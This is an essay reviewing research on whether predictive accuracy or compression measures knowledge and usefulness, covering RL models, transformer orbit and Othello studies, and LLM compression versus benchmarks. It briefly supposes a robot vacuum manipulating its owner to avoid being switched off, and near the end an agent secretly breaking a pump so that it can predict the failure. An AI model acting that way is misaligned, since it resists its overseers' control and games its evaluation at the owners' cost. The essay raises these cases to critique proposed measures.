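| | Absolute error | Squared error | Bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Anticipating predictor | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

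The tracker's code length assumes that it reserves 10 percent of the probability for a switch. The tracker does better only on absolute error, which isn't a proper score, so part of the conflict between accuracy and usefulness in these examples may come from the choice of error measure.

The conflict between prediction and usefulness remains when predictions are scored in bits. If the signal switches only once in a thousand steps, a tracker that reserves a suitable probability for a switch needs about 11 bits per thousand symbols, compared with 1,000 bits without any program. It achieves nearly 99 percent of the possible saving but never warns of a collision. A perfect predictor would give every warning, yet it would save only about 11 more bits.

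### The Minecraft pen

Kearney and colleagues then tested what happens when other predictions depend on a tracker. They placed an agent in a pen of 30 by 30 blocks in Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of blocks. The walls were two blocks high, and each had a silver column in the middle and its own colour along the base. The agent received 100 randomly chosen pixels from its view and a signal for whether it was touching something.

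The first GVF predicted whether the agent would touch something if it reached out. Two more predicted what the first GVF's prediction would be after a turn to the left or to the right. Kearney and colleagues built this network twice. In one version, the touch prediction used a tile coder, which divides the range of inputs into overlapping grids and outputs the active cells. In the other, its only input was a single bit that never changed, so it couldn't tell one place from another. Such a predictor is a tracker, because its one adjustable number rises while the agent is touching a wall and falls afterwards. The left and right predictions had adequate inputs in both versions.

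The agent kept learning for 250,000 steps in each of 30 trials. The team measured error with RUPEE (Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate), which takes a moving average of the learning method's corrections and is low when they cancel out. The single-bit touch predictor had less error by this measure than the tile-coded one. The left and right predictions built on the single-bit predictor had only slightly more error than those built on the tile-coded predictor.

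Because the pen is simple, Kearney and colleagues could also check the predictions against the real positions of the walls. They looked at 150 episodes in which the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, which put the wall on its right. The predictions built on the tile coder matched the real positions fairly well. In the single-bit version, the right-hand prediction already indicated a wall on the right when the agent was facing the wall and had not yet turned. The left-hand prediction indicated a wall on the left even as the agent turned away from the wall.

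This is good evidence that a bad prediction can pass an error check and then ruin the predictions that depend on it, but weaker evidence that accuracy and usefulness conflict. RUPEE estimates how close a predictor is to the best it can do with its own inputs, and Kearney and colleagues say that a low value doesn't imply accuracy. A predictor with one constant input quickly reaches its best, even though its predictions are worthless. Another problem is that the error for the left and right predictions measures their distance from another prediction rather than from a wall. Comparing predictions directly with the walls in the pen did identify the better predictor.

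### Judging a predictor by its inputs

Such a comparison is seldom possible outside a simple simulation, so Kearney and colleagues propose to look inside the learning process. Their method gives every input its own weight w, which determines how much the input affects the prediction, and its own step size α, which determines how quickly the weight changes. If recent corrections to a weight mostly point the same way, a bigger step would have been more efficient, so the method increases α. If they point in unrelated directions, it decreases α. An input with a large weight and a small step size is one that matters to the prediction and whose role has settled down. The proposed measure is therefore the average of

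|w|/α

over the active inputs.

In a repeat of the experiment, the step sizes alone separated the two pairs of left and right predictions. They stayed at about 0.25 for the pair built on the tracker and shrank for the pair built on the tile-coded predictor. The step sizes did not separate the two touch predictions, because the tracker's single step size also shrank. But the tracker's weight stayed small, so the combined measure ranked the tile-coded predictor above the tracker, and the predictions built on the tile-coded predictor above those built on the tracker.

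The measure needs little enough computation for an agent to calculate it while running, but Kearney and colleagues tested it in only one pen, on predictors they had chosen because one was obviously inadequate. The measure also depends on units, since an input in centimetres needs a weight a hundred times smaller than the same input in metres, though the inputs in the pen were all zeros and ones. A high score shows that the inputs suit the prediction, not that the prediction is worth making, so a prediction of a flask's weight could score very well even if the agent had no use for it. The agent in the pen had no goal, so "useful" in this experiment means useful for making other predictions.

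### Models trained to predict and used to act

Model-based reinforcement learning comes closer to testing practical usefulness, because the agent uses its predictions to earn reward. The agent learns a model that predicts the results of its actions, then picks the actions that do best according to the model. Training usually fits the model to make the observed data as likely as possible, without regard to reward, so a model that assigns the data higher probability need not give better control. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named this problem and examined its effects on simulated control tasks.

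Predicting well can conflict with being useful when a model has to leave something out. A perfect model would have no such conflict, as the limit on regret in the previous section implies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a model with limited capacity that predicts images. It may use that capacity for the background and neglect a small moving object, because the background contributes more to the squared error.

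In an invented example, a model predicts a 64 by 64 image (4,096 pixels) of a bright ball on a dark background, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. If every background pixel is off by 0.05, the squared errors add up to about 10. If the model puts the four-pixel ball in the wrong place, they add up to 8, because four pixels are wrongly dark and four are wrongly bright. A model that minimizes squared error and can fix only one of these will fix the background, even though the ball's position matters more to someone who has to hit it.

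*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys several families of solutions to this mismatch, including training models for their value in decisions. It reports that recent research has often found no correlation between a model's predictive accuracy and the quality of the resulting actions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often tolerable as long as an agent has a single task, because the model only has to be accurate about situations the agent's behaviour leads to. The mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes. A delivery robot that always uses the same corridor doesn't need a good model of the rest of the building until someone closes that corridor. The burglary forecast for the warehouse had the same weakness,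 because its records covered only nights with a guard.

### Orbits and gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used planetary orbits to test whether a network can predict a stream almost perfectly without learning the law behind it. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which predicts the planets' positions very well. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also applies to many other problems.

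Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and turned each into a sequence of 1,000 positions. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, which means the typical error was less than 1 percent of the spread of the positions. The network could also continue orbits accurately for a long time.

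Next they fine-tuned the network, training it a little further on a small new dataset, to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. This should be easy for a network that already works with masses and distances. After training on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its outputs. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. For a comparison model given the true masses and positions, the search found the correct law each time.

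A broader test gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and fine-tuned the network on each. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. They conclude that it had learned rules of thumb that work for particular tasks.

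Vafa and colleagues also tested five types of network on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. After the networks were trained on records of games, their top choice for the next move was legal about 90 percent of the time. The researchers then invented tasks that assign 0 or 1 at random to each board position, and fine-tuned the networks on a few examples of each. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same position, and should often give different answers for two games that lead to different positions.

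On a scale from 0 to 1, the transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating equal positions alike and 0.62 for telling different ones apart. A transformer without this training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The training made the other four types of model better at treating equal positions alike but worse at telling different ones apart.

When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but still got the right set of legal moves. Under Leong's proposal, a set-valued program for Othello has to output exactly that set, so mistakes about the board count against it only if they change which moves are legal. But a wrong board may be useless to someone who wants to know which player has more discs, even if the legal moves are right. Vafa and colleagues tested networks on that question and two similar ones, and the networks that did better in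 the test with random labels also learned these tasks better. This supports the test, but the evidence covers only five types of network and three questions, none of which is a practical goal.

### A reply about how the network receives its data

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the result depends on avoidable design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network an unrelated starting code for each bin, so it had to learn from data which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear read-out of a coordinate from its code had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map of space can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

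Using plain numbers instead of bins would avoid this, but Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found the reason in a simplified version with one planet per sequence. When the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data.

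Even then, the network did not arrive at Newton's law. It did so only when the researchers let it use no more than the last two positions, which suffice in Newtonian mechanics if the time steps are short. They looked for quantities that a linear formula could read from the network's internal activity:

| Positions available | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
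| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have. This long-context network had lower error over many future steps than the short-context one, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

A score in bits would presumably rank the ellipse network first, which is the right ranking for someone who compiles tables of planetary positions. But if a spacecraft fires its engine halfway through an orbit, its earlier positions no longer lie on the new orbit, while the law of gravity still holds. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and suspect that the force network would work better in unfamiliar situations.

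They didn't test that or repeat the fine-tuning experiment, so the reply explains part of the failure but doesn't show that the repaired network would pass. They also kept the sun's pull equally strong in all their simulations, so force depended only on position, whereas the masses varied in the original study. The decisive change, the limit of two positions, came from people who already knew Newton's laws.

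### Bits per character and benchmark scores

For language models, the evidence looks more favourable to prediction, at least if usefulness means test scores. A language model's forecasts give any text a code length, calculated in the same way as for any other forecast. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the code lengths of 31 publicly available models with their results on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), using the average benchmark score as a proxy for intelligence.

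The benchmarks covered general knowledge, programming and mathematics. To match these areas, the team collected web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, with 98 to 131 million characters for each area. They used text from June to October 2023, the newest available at the time, to reduce the risk that the models had trained on it. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the team measured bits per character. They gave every model 1,900 tokens of preceding text and included only base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions.

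Models with shorter codes scored higher. The correlation between average score and bits per character was −0.93, where −1 would mean that all the models lie on one falling straight line. A typical model was about 3 percentage points off the line. Three of the general benchmarks gave these results:

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The most plausible continuation of a short text | −0.88 |
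| TriviaQA | Answers to trivia questions | −0.95 |
| MMLU | Answers to exam questions in many subjects | −0.89 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the lower figure for HellaSwag to average scores above 80 percent, which leave little room for differences. The correlation for MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, strengthened to −0.93 when they measured code length on textbooks instead of web pages. The correlation was much weaker when the text was a poor match for the test, such as computer code for general knowledge or web pages for mathematics. The choice of stream therefore matters, as it did for the carved moon positions.

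These code lengths leave out the model itself. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits, over a hundred times as much as the uncompressed web pages. Huang and colleagues reply that the model's size becomes negligible if it compresses enough text. That is fair, but their measure then covers only the forecasts, not the full two-part code.

A correlation across models also doesn't show how much any particular gain in prediction improves usefulness. Training a bigger model on more and better text usually produces both shorter codes and higher scores, and that alone could create a nearly linear relationship between them. Two models could each save a million bits on 100 million characters, or 0.01 bits per character, in different ways. One might save 10 bits on each of 100,000 facts, while the other might save 0.01 bits on every character by predicting punctuation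 and page layout slightly better. Only the first is likely to answer more questions, even though the total savings are the same.

Some of the benchmarks are also close to prediction tests by design. For MMLU, the team showed the models each question without the options and counted the option with the highest probability as the answer. The score and the code length are therefore both calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to text, so we should expect some agreement between them.

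None of this measures practical usefulness, because nobody in the study used a model for practical work. Huang and colleagues also excluded models that had received further training, which are the ones most people use, because they no longer predict ordinary text well. They cite early evidence that a base model's code length is related to how well its fine-tuned version later performs, but that evidence covers only mathematics and one family of models. They also warn that the relation may not hold for models too weak to have acquired the ability in question.

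### When shorter codes don't bring higher scores

The relation has exceptions even for base models tested on benchmarks. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their code lengths would suggest. Huang and colleagues found signs that these models had trained on questions from two of the benchmarks, and left the models out of the calculation for mathematics. A later group found that models can predict computer code well and still score poorly.

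Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, first tried the earlier method on several newer programming models and found no clear correlation. They suspected that the tests were the problem. Some models had practised on instructions and exercises beforehand, while others returned placeholders such as "todo" or code in a format that the marking program couldn't read. In one benchmark, the marking program found no code in StarCoder2-3B's answers to 136 questions.

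The team therefore gave every model brief extra training on up to 4,995 examples, chosen to teach the answer format and as little else as possible. Afterwards, StarCoder2-3B gave only one empty answer. They also used a wider set of tasks, including writing, explaining and repairing code, predicting what it does, and working in several programming languages. They measured code length on files from projects started on the code-sharing website GitHub between May and November 2024.

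With these changes the relation reappeared, but it was curved. The logarithm of the score fell linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956. Each equal reduction in bits per character therefore multiplies the score by the same factor. For example, a reduction that raises a score from 10 to 13 percent would also raise a score from 50 to 65 percent. Xuyang and colleagues think the relation looked straight in the earlier study because that study covered only a short piece of the curve.

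The shape of the relationship is less certain than the title suggests. Xuyang and colleagues prefer the curve because its typical error was 0.057, against 0.115 for the straight line, but an error in a logarithm is not directly comparable with an error in the score. The curve must also flatten at some point, because no score can exceed 100 percent. The fit was clearly worse for single tasks, especially repairing code, where the benchmark had few questions and they were difficult. It was also poor for the database language SQL, which the models had seen much less of than Python. On a test with many programming languages, a model with 1.5 billion parameters beat one with 8 billion from the same series, entirely because of its results in C and C++. The researchers say that one cannot yet calculate a model's score accurately from its code length.

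A lower loss on text (that is, a shorter code) can fail to improve later results for several reasons. The text may not match the task, the answers may be in the wrong format, or the model may not have learned the part of the field that the test covers. The Othello networks suggest a fourth reason, that a model can predict legal moves without a full picture of the board. Brief training on answer format fixes only the format problem.

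### Systems with tools

In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) extend the measure to whole systems, in which a language model works with search engines, calculators and other programs. They calculate how many bits someone would have to send for the system to reproduce a target, such as the answer to a question. A tool's value is the average number of bits it saves.

In one of their experiments, a language model predicts the moves in 100 chess games, written in standard notation. The model needs 9.83 bits per move when it treats the games as ordinary text, and 6.55 bits when a chess program lists the legal moves and the model divides its probability among those alone. The chess program works like one of Leong's set-valued programs, and it saves 3.28 bits per move. Part of that saving comes from excluding strings that aren't moves at all. The model is also scored on predicting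 the moves the players made, whether or not they were good. If the players played badly, a system could save many more bits by predicting their blunders, which would not help it win.

A second experiment uses 100 questions that require information from documents. Without valid documents, the correct answer takes 24.5 bits to encode on average. Relevant documents reduce the average to 6.2 bits and shorten the encoding for every question. Irrelevant documents reduce the average only to 21.5 bits and lengthen the encoding for 24 questions. With a mixture of both, the average is 7.3 bits. These measurements give a developer more detail than a count of right answers. But Qin and Zhang count only the bits sent for each target and not the size of the tools, so a document can score well just by containing a copy of the answer.

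Measuring a result in bits can also make it look more informative than it is. In a test on proteins, one system proposed up to 32 candidates that had to pass the same checks as a given protein. A second system could use feedback on what was missing to repair candidates. Feedback raised the success rate from 68 to 98 percent and cut the average code length from 403 to 28 bits. A success takes only a few bits to record which candidate passed, while a failure takes well over 1,000 bits because the original protein must be written out. Nearly all of the 375 bits saved therefore come from the 30-percentage-point drop in failures, and the exact figure depends mostly on how many bits it takes to write out a protein.

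Qin and Zhang describe their experiments as small and exploratory, and warn against applying the numbers to systems in everyday use. They see an advantage in measuring bits rather than success rates when success is very rare. If a tool raises the chance of success from 2^−100 to 2^−10, it saves 90 bits, although both rates look like zero on a chart. A developer could take that saving as a sign that the work is going in the right direction, but a user with one attempt would still have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of success.

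## Weighting the stream by usefulness

A program can save many bits without helping anyone. The simplest way to meet Leong's condition, that the amount of the stream predicted should roughly match the usefulness of the predictions, is to give every position t in the stream a weight w_t and score a program by

Σ w_t s_t

where s_t is the number of bits the program saves at that position.

Suppose a pumping station's log contains 9,000 routine readings and ten alarms, each alarm followed by a symbol identifying which of eight pumps has failed. Program A saves 0.1 bits on each routine reading, or 900 bits in total. Program B always predicts the right pump, which saves 3 bits per alarm, or 30 in total. If a bit saved on a pump symbol counts w times as much as a bit saved on a routine reading, program A scores 900 and program B scores 30w, so program B ranks higher when w exceeds 30.

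Rewriting the stream can have the same effect. If the log repeats each pump symbol 50 times, and every copy is scored on the forecast the program made before the first one appeared, program B saves 1,500 bits. Without that scoring rule, a program that knows nothing about pumps could predict the last 49 copies from the first. Alternatively, one can score all the pump symbols but only a random one in 50 of the routine readings. Program A then saves 18 bits on average and program B saves 30, the same ratio as before.

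The scale of the weights matters if the score also subtracts program length. A program that stores the names of the ten failed pumps takes about 30 bits. Without weights its net saving is zero, but with a weight of 50 it scores 1,470. With large weights, a program can therefore score well by memorising, so a high score is no longer good evidence that it didn't succeed by luck. Keeping every weight at or below 1 prevents this, but then program B must be shorter than 30 bits to score above zero on this log, however important the pumps are.

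The weights also have to be set before the symbols appear. Suppose an alarm has a 1 percent chance of sounding at each step, and the step gets a weight of 30 if the alarm sounds and 1 if it doesn't. A program then gets its best average score by forecasting a 23 percent chance of an alarm instead of the true 1 percent. The pump symbols avoid this problem because the alarm comes before them and their weight doesn't depend on which pump has failed.

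Even well-chosen weights can't distinguish useful from useless bits at the same position. If the owner of the goods would have protected them from rain anyway, a better forecast is useless, however the bits it saves are weighted. A sum of weighted bits also can't express that the four digits of a safe's combination are worth a lot together but very little separately.

### Training on the loss of a decision

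Decision-focused learning trains a forecasting program on the loss from decisions based on its forecasts, instead of scoring the forecasts in bits. In each training round, the program makes a forecast, a fixed rule picks the best action according to that forecast, and the outcome determines the loss. Training then adjusts the program to reduce such losses. Forecasting errors that don't change any action don't affect the loss.

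Suppose the owner of the goods has a barometer with three equally common readings, which mean a 5, 30 or 90 percent chance of rain. Rain still does 100 worth of damage to unprotected goods. The program is so small that it can make only two different forecasts, so it has to treat two neighbouring readings alike:

| Readings treated alike | Forecasts | Bits per day | Daily cost if protection costs 20 | Daily cost if protection costs 40 |
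|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and middle | 17.5% and 90% | 0.60 | 18.3 | 25.0 |
| Middle and high | 5% and 60% | 0.74 | 15.0 | 28.3 |

Training for prediction selects the first row, which has the shorter code. If protection costs 20, decision-focused training selects the second row, because the goods need protection at both the middle and the high reading. Even a program with all three forecasts couldn't reduce the cost below 15. If protection costs 40, it isn't worth buying at the middle reading, and the first row is better. Decision-focused learning takes the options and their costs as given, so a program trained for one owner may be wrong for another.

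The loss is also hard to train on. It stays the same as the forecast moves, then jumps when the forecast crosses the threshold. Small adjustments to the forecast usually don't show which direction would lower the loss, so developers often replace the true loss with a smoother one.

### Models that match the world only in value

A related idea applies to agents that plan many steps ahead. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should spend it on what the agent will use the model for. Such an agent keeps an estimate v of how much reward it can expect from each state, and improves the estimate with the Bellman update

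T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

where π is the policy that picks the action A in state s, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state and γ is the discount. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same updates for every policy and every function v on two chosen lists.

A value-equivalent model can predict very badly. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be one worth 4 or one worth 6. A model that always predicts a third state, worth 5, produces the same update, so an agent that uses only these values can plan with it just as well. But the model gives zero probability to both states that can occur, so its code length is infinite.

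Adding functions to the list rules out more models. If another function gives the third state a value of 10 and the other two a value of 0, the true average is 0 and the model's is 10. Grimm and colleagues work out how quickly the set of matching models shrinks. With 100 states and four actions, a model of how states follow each other has 39,600 free numbers. If it has to match the truth for ten independent functions and four suitably different policies, up to 36,000 of those numbers may remain free. With a hundred independent functions, only the true model is left, so a model that is useful for every possible purpose has to predict everything.

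Grimm and colleagues also prove that training for likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available, because it results in a compromise across all purposes. They compared training for likelihood with training for value equivalence on three small simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Each agent collected data by acting at random, learned a model of limited capacity, and used that model to choose its behaviour. The value-equivalent models generally led to better results, especially when the model had little capacity. Grimm and colleagues conjecture that several successful systems work roughly this way, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games, though they say this ignores many details.

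This approach still requires a choice of policies and functions. In some of the experiments, the agent's own limits determined that choice, because an agent can't use a distinction that its value estimates can't represent. Otherwise the choice depends on the task. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents such models' ability to ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task as an advantage, but it is also a weakness in a measure of knowledge. A delivery robot's model could leave out the colour of the walls without making deliveries worse, but the model would be useless if the robot then had to report damaged paint.

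### Information needed to stay in existence

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information a physical system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing. They treat continued existence as the system's purpose so that nobody has to assign one.

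Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure semantic information by scrambling the system's information about its environment and seeing how this affects the system's viability, meaning how well it maintains itself. They start with a probability distribution over the states of system and environment, run it forward for a chosen time, and measure viability. They then repeat the run with some of the initial correlations between system and environment broken. Of all the partial scramblings that leave viability unchanged, they find the one that preserves the least information, and define what it preserves as the semantic information.

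In their worked example, an agent stands in the middle of five places in a row, one of which contains food. It knows which one, so it has log2 5, or about 2.32, bits of information about its environment. It can eat without moving if the food is in any of the middle three places. Scrambling the information that distinguishes those three therefore does no harm, and 1.37 bits remain. If the agent also had 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its survival, the result would still be 1.37 bits.

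This handles Flint's rock well. Rocks swapped between fields would be just as intact a year later, so their information about their surroundings counts for almost nothing. A hurricane actively maintains itself, but if it were moved to a different stretch of warm ocean, it would be doing about as well an hour later. A bird that remembers where it hid its food is different, because it would probably starve in another forest.

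Kolchinsky and Wolpert also compare the benefit of a bit with the energy needed to acquire it. Suppose a hamburger with a million joules of usable energy is in one of two places, and an organism has time to visit only one. Knowing the right place gains it half a million joules on average, which is more than 10^26 times the minimum energy needed to acquire one bit at room temperature. Bits can therefore differ enormously in value even if survival is the only goal.

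The definition still requires someone to choose the system's boundary, the time span, the starting distribution and the measure of viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy, which is high when the system is likely to be in one of only a few states. This measure would stay high if a human turned into a rhinoceros, since both have low entropy. They admit that the scientist chooses the viability function, but argue that it's less arbitrary than a utility function because it applies to any physical system and because existing is a precondition for almost any other goal. They also suggest looking for the boundaries and time spans that give the most semantic information, to identify agents automatically. That would suit Flint, who didn't want to presuppose where an agent is, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave it to future work.

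*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the definition to a simulated forager that moves at constant speed, burns fuel, and changes direction only when its sensor detects food. The researchers added errors to each new direction and measured how long the forager lived, with 10,000 runs at each of 200 noise levels. Its expected lifetime hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, and then dropped sharply. A perfect direction would take infinitely many bits to specify, but the forager only has to pass close enough to the food to pick it up. If it can detect food at ten times its pickup distance, it only needs a direction accurate to within about 6 degrees, which takes about 5 bits.

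*The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by pointing to similar thresholds in networks of coupled oscillators and in a model of a planet whose living things help to regulate its conditions. It also treats a biological version of Kelly's betting result, in which a growing population replaces the gambler's capital, as a special case of semantic information. However, *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) summarises a talk by Maurizio Magarini on bacteria that follow chemical gradients, which can maximise their chances of survival without maximising mutual information.

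*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) proposes valuing computation, as well as information, by how much more viable an agent becomes when it calculates what to do. This might help explain why a textbook is worth more than the data behind it.

Researchers disagree about whether semantic information can be defined without assigning the system a goal. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, describe viability as a property that emerges from the system's own dynamics rather than one imposed from outside. In practice, researchers still choose the function that measures viability, such as the forager's expected lifetime. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) explicitly widens the definition to information that a system needs to achieve its goal or maintain its existence.

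Survival is also a poor proxy for knowledge in some of the cases that prompted this inquiry. A textbook's contents normally do nothing to preserve the book. A robot vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology would count as knowledge only if it helped the vacuum survive, perhaps by discouraging its owner from switching it off. Flint would be concerned about such a model whether or not the vacuum acted on it.

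### Compression combined with tests

Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, rate an explanation by how much it increases the listener's understanding of some phenomenon p. They define understanding as the product of five factors:

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Information | The mutual information between the listener's memory and p, divided by K(p) |
| Compression | The shortest possible length of the relevant information, divided by the length it takes up in memory |
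| Integration | How far the relevant information overlaps with what the listener knows about other things |
| Utilisation | How well the listener does on tests that require knowledge of p |
| Self-report | 1 if the listener claims to understand p, otherwise 0 |

Cope and McBurney use AIXI, the theoretical agent based on Solomonoff's induction, to decide which tests are fair. A test is fair if AIXI gets the best possible result when given both p and the listener's background knowledge, but earns nothing when given only one or neither. If p is information about the tides, a fair test might be to steer a ship out of a shallow harbour, which takes knowledge of ships as well as tides.

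The factors multiply, so a listener who has memorised a tide table but can't use it scores zero for understanding. This excludes stored data more firmly than a penalty on length does. But a machine that falsely denies understanding human psychology also scores zero, so Flint couldn't use the measure on a system that might lie. Cope and McBurney acknowledge that neither K nor AIXI is computable, and they aren't sure that their criterion picks out the right tests.

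The utilisation factor is an example of averaging over goals, because each test has its own rewards. It is the sum

Σ 2^−K(μ) V_μ

over all fair tests μ, where V_μ is the total reward the listener earns in the test and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. A test that takes 20 more bits to describe therefore counts about a million times less. This gives toy puzzles far more weight than real harbours. A different universal machine could also change the lengths by more than 20 bits and reverse which of two tests counts for more.

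### Whose use counts

The choice of goals can decide which program counts as knowing more. In the barometer example, the program that treats the middle and high readings alike saves 3.3 a day compared with the other program if protection costs 20, and loses 3.3 a day if it costs 40. Which program has the better average therefore depends on whether most owners pay 20 or 40. A plain count of bits also depends on a choice of goals, because it is itself an average over decisions. Leong's doubt about goal-independent knowledge was therefore justified, at least for rankings of this kind.

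One could derive the weights from what people do with the predictions, but then the map on the sinking ship would score zero. Saying that the crew might have survived and used the map doesn't solve the problem, because Flint also imagines a ship whose crew doesn't know it is heading into a storm that is certain to destroy it.

Possible use therefore has to include what somebody else could do with the map. A reader of *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* suggested that a region contains accessible knowledge about a coastline to the extent that a given agent can adapt its behaviour to the coastline by looking only at the region. Under this definition, 10,000 hours of film taken from ships would contain less accessible knowledge than a map, because a helmsman would have to watch the film before steering by it. But a helmsman on the other side of the world has no reason to use the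 map, so testing whether he could would mean giving him a different goal. The reader left the definition unfinished at that point.

Chloe Thompson, whose formula compared program lengths with and without the object, thought that knowledge shouldn't disappear just because an agent doesn't care about it, but a weight of zero makes it disappear. It may be better to report how the ranking depends on the weights than to choose one set for everybody. For the pumping station, the report would say that program B is better if a pump bit is worth more than 30 routine bits. An engineer who knows what a failed pump costs can use that threshold to choose a program.

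### Agents that make their own stream dull

An agent that controls its own stream can raise its score without learning anything about the rest of the world, for example by staying in a dark, silent room where every symbol is the same as the last. With an alphabet of eight symbols, a very short program then saves nearly 3 bits per symbol, compared with 0.1 for program A on the routine readings.

This is the dark-room problem, which philosophers and neuroscientists know mainly as an objection to theories that say the brain works by minimising prediction error. The review essay *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's version, which is that staying in a dark room would be the best way to reduce surprise, and that the limited appeal of doing so shows there must be more to perception and action than reducing surprise.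 Andrew Sims regards the problem as several related concerns, including whether such theories have any substantive empirical content.

The most common reply is that surprise depends on what an agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that creatures have prior beliefs, some innate, that make being shut in a dark room very surprising. These include an aversion to low blood sugar and dehydration. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, extend this to goals in general, which they describe as high-precision predictions, meaning that errors in them carry a lot of weight. Some are innate, and others come from habit, parents or peers. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, call the answer elegant and sum it up as a bias toward optimism. The agent predicts a full belly, and when it gets hungry it reduces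 the error by finding food.

Suppose an agent expects to be fed at every step with 99 percent probability. A hundred steps in a room without food then take about 664 bits to encode, compared with 1.4 bits for a hundred well-fed steps. This gives the agent a good reason to leave, but only while it keeps expecting food. If it learned from experience, it would soon predict hunger correctly, and further steps in the room would take few bits to encode.

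The expectation of food therefore works as a preference. Similarly, in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, minimising free energy, the quantity that stands in for surprise in these theories, amounts to fitting beliefs to the world unless the agent has preferences, in which case the fit depends partly on what it values. Treating expectations as preferences may explain why animals leave dark rooms, but it doesn't help to measure knowledge, because a program that correctly forecasts hunger in the room has more knowledge of it than one that keeps forecasting food.

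Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) reply in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimises prediction error over the long term will want to explore, and so will leave the room. They say this curiosity follows from the mathematics once an agent plans over extended sequences, without being added separately. Their reply seems most convincing for an agent that will eventually have to deal with the outside world. An agent that could stay in the room forever, and had no preference against it, would have little future error to reduce by exploring.

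Weighting the stream by usefulness would lower the score for sitting in the dark, because hardly any decisions depend on what happens there. But it would also reward causing important events in order to predict them. An agent could secretly break a pump and then correctly predict which one would be found broken. An evaluator can prevent both tricks by using a stream that the agent can't influence. However, such a stream leaves out the consequences of the agent's own actions, which are often what the agent most needs to predict.
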